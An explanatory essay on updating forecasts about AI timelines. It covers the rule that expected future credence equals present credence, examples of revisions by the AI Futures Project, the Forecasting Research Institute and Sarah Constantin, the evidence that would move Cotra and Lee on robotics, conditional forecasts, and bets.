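If a reader expects to be more confident next year than she is today, she should be more confident today. More exactly, her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is:

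present credence = (chance of a result × credence after it) + (chance of no result × credence without it)

Suppose a forecaster gives self-sufficient AI by 2045 a 30% chance. She thinks a robot has a 40% chance of passing a difficult repair test next year, and that a pass would raise her estimate to 48%. Then a failure must lower it to 18%, since 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 18 = 30. If she says that a pass would raise her confidence but a failure would make no difference, she has made a mistake.

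Nobody should be able to predict whether a forecaster's next revision will, on average, be up or down. If she revises upwards again and again, she may be reacting too slowly to the evidence. But a short run proves little, because if upward and downward revisions were equally likely, four in a row would go the same way one time in eight. A good forecaster may also steadily raise her confidence in something that eventually happens, so runs in the same direction on many unrelated questions are much stronger evidence of a fault than a run on one.

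Moving a stated confidence back and forth can also be a fault. If someone starts at 50%, the squares of all their changes should add up to about 0.25 on average by the time they learn the answer. A move from 50% to 80% adds 0.3², or 0.09. If they go from 50% to 80% and back three times, those six moves add up to 0.54, and they are probably overreacting to the news.

The rule applies to probabilities, and median dates can mislead us about whether someone has broken it. Suppose a forecaster always gives self-sufficient AI a 5% chance of arriving in the next year. Her median date is then always about 13 and a half years away, so it moves a year later every year until the AI arrives. Her estimate of the yearly chance never changes, though critics might accuse her of endlessly postponing her forecast.

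The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its April forecast had. Three months later, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to the middle of 2030 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Both medians are for the date when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

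Moves of several years within twelve months are a good reason to put wide ranges around the dates, though these revisions don't show a steady drift. The reasons for the April move also overlap. Kokotajlo lists a new version of METR's time horizon, results from new models and a shorter doubling time, which he cut from 5.5 months to four. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thinks an AI needs, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new pace. But Opus 4.6 was also one of the models whose results supported the faster trend, so he would be counting it twice unless it impressed him in a way the trend didn't capture.

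In mid-2025, and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to rate how much AI will have affected society by 2040. Panellists used a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity is at 8 and agriculture is at 9. The average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

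Most people hardly changed their estimates. About 15% went up by more than a point, and 11% went down by as much. The superforecasters and the experts had seen the same nine months of news, so their two increases are closer to one revision than to two. The superforecasters' increase is more interesting because it closed about half the gap between them and the experts. If they keep moving towards the experts in later updates, they should ask why they didn't expect to.

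Sarah Constantin has publicly revised parts of her view on AI. In April 2023 she wrote that she didn't fear advanced AI, largely because she doubted that current methods would ever produce real intelligence. In *Rethinking AI*, she withdraws that argument and expects the industry to create real minds eventually. She had also thought that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, since ordinary industrial robots were cheaper and chatbots were more profitable. After the robotics company Figure raised $675 million, she concluded that people don't avoid expensive or weird projects for long when the rewards are large enough.

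She still thinks AI will have to learn about the physical world through experiments, because papers and manuals leave out too much. This is sensible, because Figure's funding shows that investors will pay for an attempt, not that the robots will work. But she gives no probabilities or dates, so we can't tell how much she changed her mind or whether the evidence justified the change.

### What would move Cotra and Lee

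Clara Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would watch over the next two or three years. The table shows how each result would affect their views. They stated some of these reactions, and the others follow from their arguments.

| What happens | Cotra's view | Lee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands improve steadily | Supports her date | Moves his date earlier |
| Output of cheap, easily repaired humanoid robots takes off, even with poor hands | Supports her date | Moves his date much earlier |
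| General-purpose robotics stagnates | Moves her date later | Changes little, since he expects slow progress |
| Specialised robots take over more work at the chip manufacturer TSMC, but few humanoids appear | Supports her date | Supports his view that people will remain essential |
| The number of people AI needs falls to a few thousand | Strongly supports her date | Contradicts his view that the remaining jobs are too scattered |

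Specialised robots at TSMC would not settle the argument between Lee and Cotra, because each would count them as support for their own view. Lee thinks companies will automate 95 to 99% of a job with a machine bolted to the floor and hire a person for the rest. He sees humanoid robots as the sign that the last few percent might be automated too. Cotra cares about how much of the work machines do, whatever their shape.

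Evidence about robot hands could settle more of the disagreement. Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, while Lee doubts that their bodies are good enough. Cotra's view would gain support if a new AI model made existing robots useful without new hardware, and Lee's would if models kept improving but the robots still couldn't pick up an egg. Cotra would also like to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls as production grows. If nobody knows how to build one, the delay could be much longer.

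The number of people AI needs would be the most direct measure. If it is now 30 million, which fits Cotra's guess, it would have to halve every eight months to reach 1,000 in ten years, and should be below four million after two years. If it were still 30 million at the end of 2028, Cotra could argue that general-purpose robots would bring a sudden drop later, but the drop would have to be very steep.

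None of these signs is much evidence for or against Cotra's route through tiny biological machines. Suppose 35 of her 50 percentage points come from robots and 15 from that route. If robotics stagnated enough to cut the 35 to 5, her total would still be 20%, well above Lee's.

On AI research, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she would like companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. Unlike the share of code AI writes, this figure would show how far the companies trust AI to check its own work.

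### Conditional forecasts

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how particular test results would change their forecasts. The participants first estimated an 8 to 20% chance of a tripling in the pace of AI progress, as cited earlier beside Jack Clark's forecast. A tripling meant that effective computing power would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. They then estimated the chance again, assuming that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month.

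| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a tripling | 20% | 8% |
| Chance if AI beats researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

If AI passes this test, the gap between the groups should shrink from 12 percentage points to 2.5. If it fails, the superforecasters should become more doubtful, and the gap may not shrink. For example, if the superforecasters gave AI a 30% chance of passing, their 8% would have to fall to about 4% after a failure. The rule about averages applies exactly to one person but only roughly to a group's median. The experts' answer hardly changed, either because they already expected AI to pass or because they didn't think passing would matter much.

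An easier test would have been less useful. Both groups said that AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of research problems that take about a day, wouldn't tell them much because many of them already expected it by 2027.

Early results on longer work favour the doubters. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research and that expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The three plan to repeat the test with better models. Cotra has said it would be powerful if Narayanan, a well-known sceptic, changed his mind after looking at data on AI research, and his own project could produce such data.

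The pilot also found a disagreement that no test of AI research would resolve, because people who agreed about AI's ability to do research could still disagree about its effects on physical industries such as power and mining. METR asked about extreme events, such as the world's energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters were divided about that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects. With only 18 participants, the exact figures are unreliable, but the dispute resembles the one between Cotra and Lee.

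### Bets

Cotra and Lee could also bet. A direct bet on self-sufficient AI by 2036 would be hard to settle, and the winner would wait ten years for the money. At 5% interest, $100 paid in ten years is worth about $61 today. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy by then may value the money even less.

A bet on a sign that would appear sooner works better. For example, a contract could pay $100 if manufacturers build a million humanoid robots in 2029. If Cotra thinks this has a 60% chance, Lee thinks it has a 20% chance, and Lee sells her the contract for $40, each expects to gain $20. The result favours Cotra's estimate by 3 to 1 if the robots are built, and Lee's by 2 to 1 if they aren't.

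We could learn something about 2036 from the bet only if both bettors also said beforehand how the result would change their main forecasts. Cotra might say that a million robots would raise her forecast from 50% to 65%. A failure would then have to lower it to 27.5%. If she wanted a failure to lower it only to 45%, a success could raise it only to about 53%. Writing down both numbers stops either bettor from treating a win as decisive but dismissing a loss.

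The terms of a bet also have to match the claim. Constantin is willing to bet that every drug entering clinical trials will have been tested in a laboratory on something like cells in a dish before any test on animals. If she wins, it will show that AI still needs experiments, but not that it needs people, because a robot could carry out the experiments.
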